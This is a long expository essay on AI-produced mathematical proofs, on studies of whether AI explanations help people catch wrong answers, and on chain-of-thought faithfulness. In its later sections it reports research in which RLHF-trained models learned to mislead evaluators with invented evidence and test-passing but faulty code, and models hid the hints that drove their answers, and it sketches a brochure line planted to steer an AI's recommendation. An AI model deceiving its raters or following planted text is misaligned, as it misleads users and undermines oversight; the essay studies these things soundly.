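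Experts also cannot always check an entire proof. Riehl recounts in *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?* that twelve referees spent four years on Thomas Hales's 1998 proof of the Kepler conjecture. They reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check all the computer calculations. A later formal proof made it unnecessary to rely on their estimate.

So the rival view seems right about truth. Running a checker frees a sceptic from taking a mathematician's word, even though it doesn't show anyone why a step holds. That independence is much of what De Toffoli and Duede want from a proof.

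They have a stronger case on whether mathematicians have gained what they wanted. Niels Henrik Abel proved in 1824 that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve equations containing x⁵. A few years later Évariste Galois found a way to tell which equations can be solved using arithmetic and roots, such as x⁵ = 2, and which can't, such as x⁵ = x + 1. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) observes that mathematicians have essentially forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's ideas transformed algebra. Abel had already proved the theorem, so Galois must have contributed something else.

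Weatherall and Wolfson, in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, go further and argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to add to knowledge. Kempe's proof supports the claim that it isn't necessary, because the proof was wrong and yet Heawood, Appel and Haken all built on it. The claim that it isn't sufficient is harder to accept when the proof settles a famous conjecture. The Riemann proof has given mathematicians very good grounds for believing something they weren't sure of, even though "we don't even know why the theorem is true", as Kevin Buzzard said in late November (quoted by McBurnett).

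### What understanding is good for

People can use a theorem without understanding its proof, but they usually need to understand the proof to improve the result. The papers OpenAI released in October 2026 include a proof of the **quasi-Riemann hypothesis**. The Riemann hypothesis says that every nontrivial zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, while this weaker version says only that no zero has a real part greater than some fixed number less than 1. One of the papers proves it with 7/8 as that number, and another with 11/12.

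*A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) assumes OpenAI's 7/8 theorem without examining its proof. The constant in the title is zero if the Riemann hypothesis is true and positive if it is false, and the assumption lowers the known upper limit from 0.2 to about 0.14. In *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, Liu (2026) instead studied the proof, found that one component still behaved well to the left of 7/8, and adjusted others to move the line further left.

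AI may make human understanding less necessary for such extensions. In *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, Sang (2026) used AI to read OpenAI's argument and develop parts of a refinement, though one of the main ideas was Sang's own. The result depends on parts of OpenAI's work that Sang had not verified. McBurnett also reports that the company Axiom extended the method of the full Riemann proof to many other number systems in ten days, assuming that three published theorems are correct.

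Understanding also helps people notice when a system has answered the wrong question. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The disproof relies on advanced algebra that Lean's libraries did not contain. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes how a research team had an automated system translate the disproof into Lean. The system used placeholders for the missing algebra, and Lean accepted code that proved nothing. A second team completed a formal proof, but only by assuming the two deepest results it needed, so their code answers the narrower question of whether the disproof works if those results are true. Buzzard's four questions should expose both problems, but someone who knows how the disproof works will know where to look for them.

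Somebody has to understand a proof to repair an error in it. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, and a referee's questions soon exposed a gap. Wiles worked on the gap for about a year, partly with Richard Taylor. In September 1994 he saw exactly why his method failed, and realised that this was what he needed to make an abandoned approach work. A formally verified proof shouldn't have gaps like this, but it may reveal errors elsewhere. Quanta Magazine reports that an AI system constructed a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had ruled out. The construction is good evidence that the paper is wrong, but people need to understand the paper to find out which step failed and which later results depended on it.

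Kempe's mistake shows the value of knowing where a method stops working. Kempe planned to remove one country from the map, colour the rest, and then find a colour for the missing country. Suppose it has four neighbours, coloured red, green, blue and yellow in order around it. The red neighbour belongs to a connected block of red and blue countries. If the blue neighbour is outside that block, swapping red and blue throughout the block turns the red neighbour blue and frees red for the missing country. If the blue neighbour is inside the block, the block separates the green neighbour from the yellow one, so swapping green and yellow on the green neighbour's side frees green.

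Every map has a country with five neighbours or fewer, so Kempe also had to deal with the case of five. That case can take two swaps, and Heawood noticed that the first may break the wall the second relies on. Because he understood this flaw, he could also see that Kempe's method still proves that no map needs six colours, since one swap is always enough when five are available. A checker that simply rejected Kempe's proof would not have given Heawood this theorem.

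### Unpacking the quasi-Riemann proof

People sometimes come to understand a proof after they have accepted the result. Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that he counts a result as understood once a person can rebuild it from its central idea. Number theorists moved towards this fairly quickly with the quasi-Riemann proof, and had unpacked much of the argument by 19 October, when Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) appeared. They had long expected that any proof would need new concepts, but this one didn't. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

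Some of those ideas were Dunn's own, developed with Maksym Radziwiłł for a different problem in number theory. That probably helps to explain the speed, because the experts already had the concepts and had only missed the connection between them. Even so, Georgia Tech's *Dunn's Research Contributes to OpenAI's Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* reports that on 23 October Dunn believed the paper with the line at 11/12 was correct, but he and others were still trying to find out what made its arguments work and how far the method could go.

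In November, *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)* (Ji, 2026) gave a shorter proof intended to be more readable. OpenAI's papers had used special features of a number system built from the square root of −3. Ji instead used the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1.

Ji's proof estimates one carefully chosen sum in two ways. The first estimate shows that the whole sum is small. The second splits it into a main part and a remainder, and shows that the remainder is small too. The main part must therefore also be small, which would be impossible if the zeta function had a zero too far to the right.

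Ji lists three reasons why the new proof is shorter. It uses a version of a key function for which some troublesome terms vanish, it cites a published theorem instead of deriving a similar one, and it handles a single function instead of a whole family. The tradeoff is a much weaker result, with the line at 599/600 instead of 7/8. But the proof shows that the special features of the first number system weren't essential, which was hard to tell from OpenAI's papers alone.

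The proof of the full hypothesis has since made all these lines obsolete as facts about the zeta function by showing that no zeros lie to the right of 1/2. People may still read Ji's paper to learn how the method works, though they no longer need it to know where the zeros can lie.

### Work on the full Riemann proof

The full proof is far longer and uses much more machinery. According to Torres, Scott Aaronson expected it to take years to distil the ideas. People started at once, though, and McBurnett lists several new versions that had appeared by 30 November, ten days after the release:

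| Version | Who produced it | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Original Lean proof | Levent Alpöge, with Claude | 17 million lines |
| Shortened Lean proof | Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, with Claude | About 300,000 lines |
| Exposition | Michael Rubinstein, directing Claude, Codex and Gemini | 265 pages |
| Outline of the shortened proof | Michael Rubinstein | 45 pages |
| Readable account, with a list of steps taken on trust | Jimmie Adriazola, with Claude | 73 pages |

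Bartosz Naskręcki also made an illustrated map of the original proof. Naskręcki (2026), in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, divides it into 14 components and summarises it in three steps:

1. Certain sums over prime numbers stay below a limit throughout a long range, such as from 10,000 to 1,000,000, and there are ranges like this as far out as one likes.
2. A zero to the right of the line at 1/2 would eventually push such a sum over its limit, so there are no zeros there.
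3. The zeta function has a symmetry that pairs each nontrivial zero on the left of the line with one on the right, so there are none on the left either.

The second and third steps use methods number theorists know well. Almost all the difficulty is in the first step, which relies on extremely long chains of theta lifts, operations that carry information from one family of highly symmetric functions to another. A reader of the map can therefore say roughly how the proof goes, but not why its hardest claim is true. According to Boston Review, philosophers disagree about whether understanding a proof means reconstructing its plan or having the abilities needed to carry out the reasoning. The map helps much more with reconstructing the plan than with acquiring those abilities.

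*Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) suggests that an incomprehensible proof may have an equivalent version that people can follow. Letovsky thinks comprehensibility depends largely on how short a proof is once it is written in familiar concepts and without repetition. Sernau's version, 58 times shorter than the original, is encouraging evidence. But it would still take three and a half days to read at one line per second, and some proofs may not shrink enough. After fifty years, mathematicians still have no proof of the four-colour theorem that a person can check by hand.

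Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians attended a talk on the proof by Thorne, a number theorist, in Cambridge on 1 December. A specialist could lecture on the proof eleven days after its release, which is a good sign that people understand it. The written accounts are weaker evidence of human understanding because AI models drafted much of the text, and someone can direct a model to write 265 pages without being able to defend them against objections.

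### Tao's case for rewarding digestion

Tao breaks mathematical problem-solving into five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, writing it up clearly, having other mathematicians digest and accept it, and making it part of the standard theory that students learn. AI has greatly accelerated the first two stages, but the last two depend on human readers with limited time. Tao therefore expects proofs to pile up faster than people can absorb them.

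Mathematicians have traditionally given most of the credit to whoever proves a theorem first. This worked fairly well when proving a theorem usually meant understanding it. Tao now wants the field to give less credit for being first and more for explaining, refereeing and putting results into their definitive form. He points out that applications often have to wait for this work, and that AI systems learned mathematics from what it produced.

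In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) uses his own career as an example of how the old system misjudges people's work. He made his name by solving a well-known problem, using a definition from a paper he had never submitted to a journal. He thinks inventing the definition was the greater achievement, but the theorem brought him the status. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes that new and compelling "motivated explanations" should earn academic credit similar to what people get for solving open problems.

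It is harder to judge whether an explanation is good than whether a proof is correct, and AI can imitate some features of good explanations. Tao finds that AI-written mathematics often covers trivial steps at length and new ideas too briefly. He also warns that a proof can be too polished. Human authors tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apology or a lemma written with unusual care, and these signs show readers where to slow down.

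Tao suggests, as a rule of thumb, that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He would regard a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a program has verified it. This rule is sensible for journals, which give authors credit. But if it applied to releasing proofs at all, it would have kept Alpöge's code private, and Sernau and Rubinstein would have had nothing to shorten or explain.

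### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Tao's proposal will achieve little if people can't learn the ideas that AI systems find. In a study first released in 2023, Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues looked for ideas in AlphaZero and tested whether chess players could learn them. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that became far stronger than any human by playing against itself, without studying human games.

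The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal calculations for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept a pattern only if it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human games and a weaker version of AlphaZero chose better moves after training on examples of it.

Four top grandmasters then tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated these patterns. They studied AlphaZero's answers, with no explanation in words, and then tried new positions based on the same patterns. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often than before, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

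The experiment was small. Each grandmaster saw only about a dozen positions per round, so the smallest gain amounts to about one extra correct answer. No comparison group took the final test without studying AlphaZero's answers, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The grandmasters did apply what they learned to new positions, which is one part of understanding, but they didn't have to explain why the moves were good.

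The researchers had also discarded every pattern that the weaker program couldn't learn. The grandmasters' success is therefore evidence about AlphaZero's more teachable ideas, and the grandmasters may never have seen the ideas that people would find hardest to learn.

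## Do explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones?

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves could safely assume that the moves were good. People who ask an AI system about a contract or a rash can't safely assume that its answer is right, and few of them have a certificate or a proof checker to verify it. They usually have only the answer and a few paragraphs of reasons.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes between how sensible an explanation seems to readers (its plausibility) and how well it helps them achieve their goal (its utility). For someone deciding whether to accept an answer, an explanation is useful if it makes right answers easier to accept and wrong ones easier to reject. It can do this even if it doesn't match the process that produced the answer.

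### Explanations that settle the question

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a person's decisions only if it lets them verify the answer. It gives two examples in which an AI supports its answer by highlighting part of a text.

In one example, the question is where Albert Einstein was born. The AI answers Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted biography that gives Ulm as his birthplace. That sentence is all the reader needs to check the answer. In the other, the question is whether a film review is positive. The AI says that it is and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. But the reviewer goes on to complain about the characters and ends by calling the film terrible. A reader who stops at the highlighted words will accept a wrong answer. To be safe, she would have to read the whole review, and she could then answer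 the question without the AI.

Fok and Weld compare useful explanations to certificates. If an AI says that a maze has a way out and marks the path, anyone can check the answer by following the path. But a marked path that runs through a wall doesn't prove there is no way out, because another path may exist.

An explanation that people can verify makes even a poor AI useful. Suppose a person sorting pictures into 1,000 categories is right 80% of the time, and an AI is right only 10% of the time. If the AI's explanations let her recognise its right answers, she can accept those and sort the rest herself. Her accuracy will then be about 82% (10% from the AI, plus 80% of the remaining 90%).

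To support their thesis, Fok and Weld went through 29 comparisons from earlier studies. In five of them, the explanation let people verify the answer, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In the other 24, the explanation didn't let people verify the answer, and only three showed a similar benefit. Even in those three, people did as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. But Fok and Weld decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification, and they already knew the results, so experiments published since then are a fairer test.

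### Why overall accuracy misleads

Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and readers have to accept or reject each one.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct decisions overall | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 | 72 of 80 (90%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 76% | 55% |
| Reader 2 | 56 of 80 (70%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 68% | 65% |
| Someone who accepts everything | 80 of 80 (100%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 80% | 50% |

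The person who accepts every answer without reading it has the highest overall accuracy of the three. When a system is usually right, an explanation can raise overall accuracy just by making people agree with the system more often. The average in the last column gives right and wrong answers equal weight, so accepting everything scores 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

Which reader to prefer also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Reader 2 does the least harm if accepting a wrong answer is more than twice as harmful as rejecting a right one. Below that ratio, accepting every answer does the least harm. Reader 1 is never the best choice, despite being correct more often than Reader 2.

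Researchers call it **overreliance** when people accept an AI's wrong answer. Fok and Weld point out that this label can be unfair. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, the person is sensible to accept the AI's answer, even when it turns out to be wrong. That is a good defence of the person's judgment, but an organisation that pays the person to catch the AI's mistakes is wasting its money.

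### Measuring whether readers can catch errors

Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure that deals with this problem. They call it **error verifiability**: how well a model's justification helps a rater judge whether its answer is right. A rater judges each answer without the justification and then with it. The answers fall into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the rater judged it correctly without the justification. The score, v_bal, is the average of the rater's accuracy in the four groups after seeing the justification:

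v_bal = (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP) / 4

The example below comes from Tulu 3.1, a small open model, partway through its training. The questions were school maths problems.

| Group | The answer was | Without the justification, the rater | Accuracy with the justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP (false positive) | wrong | accepted it | 0.717 |
| TN (true negative) | wrong | rejected it | 0.872 |
| FN (false negative) | right | rejected it | 0.872 |
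| TP (true positive) | right | accepted it | 0.955 |

The average score is 0.854, where guessing would score 0.5 and always judging correctly would score 1. To score well, justifications have to correct raters' mistakes without changing their correct judgments.

Zhu and colleagues mostly used AI models as raters because people are slow and expensive. To check this choice, they also asked 19 undergraduates to judge answers to competition maths problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. The difference is about four judgments out of 152, so the justifications may have done no harm, but there is no sign that they helped. The AI raters agreed only moderately with the students.

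When the AI raters had to judge the same answers without working anything out, justifications raised their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%. The students, by contrast, could often do the maths themselves. Zhu and colleagues infer that a justification is most useful to a rater who couldn't have got the same information alone.

More accurate models usually had lower verifiability scores. On the school maths problems, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 got 78% of the answers right and scored 0.804 for verifiability. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger Chinese model, got 96% right and scored 0.569. When one of its wrong answers had fooled a rater, its justification exposed the mistake only 7% of the time. One exception was Llama 4 Maverick, which got 90% right on harder maths problems and had the best verifiability score of the seven models tested on them. The comparison also puts strong models at a slight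 disadvantage, because they get the easy questions right and their remaining mistakes tend to be on hard questions, where mistakes are harder to see.

Zhu and colleagues then tried to improve the justifications without changing the answers. Numbered steps, simpler language and more formal language didn't reliably help. Using less certain language when a model was less confident didn't reliably help either, because the models were often confident in wrong answers.

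Giving raters new information worked better. For maths, a model compared each answer with other attempts at the same question and pointed out where they disagreed, which raised scores by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and added a note to any that were wrong, which raised scores by 0.03 to 0.09. The improvement on factual questions is unsurprising because the notes tell raters where the mistakes are, but raters are then trusting the stronger model.

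### Source passages or an AI's explanation?

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared explanations with the sources. They asked 162 people to vet answers to questions such as where a study took place and what it found. An AI had supposedly extracted the answers from three news articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong, and the researchers had made these plausible. For example, one article reported that giving predators other food had reduced attacks on nests from 53% to 22%. The wrong answer was that it had raised breeding success by 35%.

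One group could open the full article. Another saw three paragraphs that a search program had picked because their words matched the answer. A third saw an AI-written explanation and couldn't open the article.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Overall accuracy | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Right answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |
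| Wrong answers rejected | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |

The last two rows are estimates based on each group's overall accuracy and the share of answers it accepted, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. People who saw explanations accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and they were just as confident as the others. The differences in overall accuracy are small enough to be due to chance, so a manager who looked only at that row would probably choose the explanations because they save time.

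Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and say whether it was correct, but they had asked the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. The model sometimes explained why an answer was wrong anyway, but participants were mostly reading arguments in favor of the answers when they thought they were reading checks. A model that had looked for mistakes might have helped them more.

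The three groups were about equally accurate on simple facts, such as the location of a study. The explanations lowered accuracy more when the answer was a list or a summary, which people can't check by finding a single word in the text.

### Fact-checking with the evidence at hand

People can be given an explanation and its sources together. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to assess, including one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. For each claim, participants saw an AI's verdict and how certain it was, and could open two documents on the same screen. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and others saw an explanation of the AI's level of certainty. Participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

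Participants used the AI's prediction 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. The group that saw no explanation used 36% of the wrong predictions, the group that saw an explanation of the verdict used 39%, and the group that saw an explanation of the AI's certainty used 32%. These differences could easily be due to chance, so Warren and colleagues found no sign that explanations increased overreliance.

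Participants also used the documents much more than people usually do. About two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, whereas in earlier studies cited by Warren and colleagues, only 10–28% of people clicked on the links an AI gave them. Having the documents on the same screen probably helped, and the explanations, which quoted the documents, may have helped too. When an explanation didn't fit the document it quoted, some participants noticed and became suspicious. But explanations also replaced some of the reading. Among people who saw no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55–57% of people who saw one.

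Everyone in this experiment could open the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents reduced overreliance. Participants also lost nothing by asking for more research, whereas a journalist with a deadline might accept more of the AI's verdicts. The researchers had removed the names of the sources and told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable. Some participants then took statistics as a sign of a trustworthy source, so a document full of invented numbers might have fooled them.

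### When readers cannot check the explanation

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose problems that their participants probably couldn't solve. They recruited 125 people who had finished high school and showed them AI answers to maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a small bonus for each correct judgment.

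People who saw only the answer accepted 60% of the right ones and 54% of the wrong ones, which is little better than guessing. With an explanation that argued for the answer, they accepted 74% of the right ones and 58% of the wrong ones. With the model's full written reasoning, the figures were 75% and 54%. A fourth group saw arguments both for and against the answer, and accepted 68% of the right ones and 47% of the wrong ones. In this sample, only the two-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers and clearly lowered acceptance of wrong ones.

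Palod and colleagues define "false trust" as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest, at 47%, when people saw no explanation. It was between 42% and 44% with one-sided explanations, including a summary of the model's reasoning, and 41% with arguments on both sides. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that one-sided explanations increase false trust. Each acceptance rate is also based on only about 100 judgments, so the differences in how often people accepted wrong answers could be due to chance. The experiment is better evidence that explanations help people accept right answers than that they make wrong ones more convincing. Showing both sides looks promising, but needs a larger trial.

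Bad explanations may have helped participants spot wrong answers. When participants found the model's reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of its answers, and 56% of their judgments were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 36%, and 67% of their judgments were correct. Answers were wrong more often when the reasoning looked muddled, so participants were right to be suspicious. They would lose this warning sign if the model always wrote clearly.

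In some tasks, even an expert could not verify the answer. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict from a short profile whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a student had passed a course. Participants saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, either alone or with an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

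The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, but people who saw them followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. This fits Fok and Weld's thesis well. Two students with the same profile can get different results, so an explanation based on the profile can't show which of them passed.

### The LSAT and the visual puzzles

The best recent result for explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 80 university students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, along with ChatGPT-5's answers. They chose the questions so that six of the ten answers were right. Three of the four groups of students also saw additional material.

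| What students saw | AI right: student gave the same answer | AI wrong: student found the right answer | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and AI explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and the AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who saw only the AI's answers scored below the 60% they would have got by copying them all. Those who also saw its explanations scored well above 60%, and 24 points higher than the answer-only group. About two-thirds of that gap came from accepting more right answers, and about a third from correcting more wrong ones. So the explanations helped students tell right answers from wrong ones, but even these students left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

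Cohen and colleagues got a different result with visual puzzles, in which people work out the rule behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing picture. The AI was again right on six out of ten. Among 100 participants, those working alone got 24.6% right, and those who saw the AI's answers got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding an explanation, a heatmap of the parts of the picture that affected the answer, or the AI's probabilities made no significant difference. People who read explanations corrected 16% of the AI's mistakes, and those who saw probabilities corrected 38%, but this difference could also be due to chance.

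In a smaller study, 27 people solved similar puzzles in stages. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8%, when they saw the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation.

### Why the task matters

Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations suit the LSAT because its questions are also in words. A student can compare each sentence of the explanation with the passage it refers to. In a visual puzzle, she has to turn a sentence about rows and shapes back into a picture before she can check it. But they admit they can't be sure this is the reason. The puzzle explanations came from an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and may have been worse.

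The LSAT result counts against Fok and Weld's list of explanations that don't let people verify an answer, which includes explanations of logical reasoning. It counts less against their thesis, because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a good explanation can show why one option follows from the passage and the others don't. The AI's explanations worked better than the experts' on the same questions, which suggests that whether people can verify an answer depends on how well the explanation is written as well as on the task. However, Cohen and colleagues didn't test students on the LSAT without any AI, so it's unclear whether students did better with the AI than they would have alone.

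What readers could compare the explanation with also helps explain the other experiments' results. The LSAT students had the passage in front of them, and Warren's participants could open the documents. Irons's participants who read AI explanations couldn't see the article, so true and false explanations looked much the same to them. Palod's participants had the whole problem but didn't know enough physics or maths to test the steps. Marusich's participants had nothing that could settle the matter, and an expert in their place wouldn't have either.

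This is only a comparison between studies that differ in many other ways. A direct test would give two groups the same explanations, one with the source and one without, and count how many wrong answers each group catches. Until someone runs that test, the pattern is still a sensible everyday guide. If an AI says that a tenant may keep a dog and cites clause 14 of the lease, the tenant should read clause 14. If it explains why house prices will fall next year, the explanation may be worth reading, but she can't use it to check whether the prediction is right.

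### Training models to win approval

Models may also learn to write explanations that mislead people. In **reinforcement learning from human feedback** (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the first model to get higher predicted ratings. If the raters can't always tell when an answer is wrong, the model can get higher ratings by seeming right more often, even if it isn't right more often.

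Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using small models that are now several generations old. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. People had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The evaluators didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

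For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two versions of the training. The first used ratings from a public website where users compare chatbots. After this training, people approved of the model's answers 9 percentage points more often, although the model was hardly more accurate, and the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 47% to 70%. The second used ratings of arguments about this kind of question. After that training, the share of wrong answers people accepted rose from 41% to 65%, and their judgments were wrong 58.5% of the time, more often than if they had guessed at random.

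Although nobody had asked them to mislead anyone, the models had learned to invent evidence or quote it selectively, and to give arguments that were consistent but false. In the programming task, the share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18 percentage points. The trained model wrote programs that were harder to read and that passed the few simple tests evaluators usually tried, but failed on harder cases.

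Two details limit what we can conclude from the study. Wen and colleagues trained the programming model by rewarding it for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, not by using human ratings. They did this to imitate the way people had checked programs in a pilot study. In the reading task, evaluators had three minutes for passages that would take most people about fifteen minutes to read. They had to rely heavily on the model's argument, and might have caught more mistakes with more time. But people often use AI because they don't have time to read the whole document.

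Later evidence from Zhu and colleagues points in a similar direction, though less strongly. They followed two small open models through training, including a stage that teaches a model to favour the preferred answer in a pair. After that stage, raters caught fewer wrong answers in 14 of 16 comparisons across four sets of questions. For Tulu's answers to the school maths problems, the share of errors that raters caught after first being fooled fell from 72% to 60%.

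Unlike Wen's models, Tulu became much more accurate on those problems during the same stage, rising from 66% to 82%. Someone who reads 100 of its answers would see about 18 wrong ones instead of 34. Even if all the wrong answers were the kind that fools raters at first, the number the rater missed would fall from about 10 to about 7. The reader could end up believing fewer false things, even though each remaining mistake is harder to catch.

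Zhu and colleagues say that verifiability barely changed over training, but in their detailed results the score rose from start to finish for both models on all four sets of questions, mainly because raters got better at recognising right answers. Raters did worse on wrong answers that they had rejected before seeing the justification. In all eight cases, they accepted more of these after reading the finished model's justifications than after reading the original model's. This may be partly because the finished models' mistakes were on harder questions. The raters were also AI models, so people might have reacted differently. To avoid the problem, developers could reward justifications that make mistakes easier to find. Some researchers have begun to train models to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow.

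## Can an AI's stated reasoning or internal workings serve as the check?

People can check an AI's reasoning for mistakes in the argument for an answer. As with a formal proof, it doesn't matter where the argument came from. They can also use the reasoning to learn whether the system was trying to answer truthfully, but then the reasoning has to be faithful to the process that produced the answer.

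Faithfulness matters most when the argument doesn't settle the question. Suppose a company asks an AI system to read 400 documents and choose between two suppliers. The system recommends the first and gives several true reasons. But the first supplier's brochure contains a line in tiny print telling AI systems to recommend it, and without that line the system would have chosen the other. A manager could check every reason and find no mistake, so she also needs to know what caused the recommendation.

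Many language models write out a **chain of thought**, in which they reason towards an answer before giving it. If this text were always faithful to how the model reached its answer, the manager could look there for the line in the brochure.

### Giving a model a hint

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. Another was a message that the user had gained unauthorised access to the correct answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint.

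Claude mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left it out were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

The researchers also trained a model in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer and choosing that answer earned a reward. The model learned to follow the hint almost every time, but in most settings it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases. Sometimes it wrote a long argument for the wrong answer instead.

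In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the first experiment on 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash admitted the hint's influence least often, in 39.7% of cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale most often, in 89.9%. A model's family and training predicted how often it admitted the influence better than its size did.

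Users who see only the final answer learn much less. Using a keyword count, Young found that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. Young suspects that models suppress the admission. A simpler explanation for at least some of the gap is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

These percentages also depend on who decides what counts as an admission. In related work, Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The 2025 and 2026 figures may therefore not be directly comparable.

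*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A doctor may explain a diagnosis without naming the colleague who first suggested it, and her reasons may still be the ones that convinced her. Similarly, a hint may change a model's answer by changing the steps the model writes, and those steps are then a true but incomplete account. This is a fair criticism of the word "unfaithful", but the manager still needs to know about the line in the brochure, which even a faithful chain of thought may leave out.

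### Do the written steps produce the answer?

Researchers can test whether a model uses its chain of thought by inserting a mistake into it. If the final answer changes accordingly, the model was relying on that step. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tried this in 2023 and found that reliance varied greatly between tasks and that larger models tended to rely on their written steps less. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports the opposite trend, so size alone is a poor guide to whether a model relies on its written steps.

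*Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares a model's written reasoning with its internal activity. It uses a probe, a simple program trained to predict the model's final answer from that activity at each point in the text. On easy factual questions, the probe could often predict the answer long before the text revealed it, so a large part of the later reasoning had little effect. On difficult science questions, the internal answer developed more gradually as the model wrote. When the text contained a change of mind, the probe usually showed a change inside the model too.

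This difference between easy and hard questions makes sense because an ordinary language model does a fixed amount of calculation for each word it writes. If a problem needs more than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as people use paper for long division. Many of the questions in the hint experiments were easy enough for a model to answer without written steps, so the experiments may make chains of thought look less informative than they are on harder work. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models had trouble hiding their intentions from a monitor when the task required them to reason in writing.

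### Reasoning that people cannot read

A chain of thought can reveal misbehaviour even if it isn't a complete account of how the model works. Researchers call this monitorability. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that a test of faithfulness doesn't establish monitorability, or vice versa.

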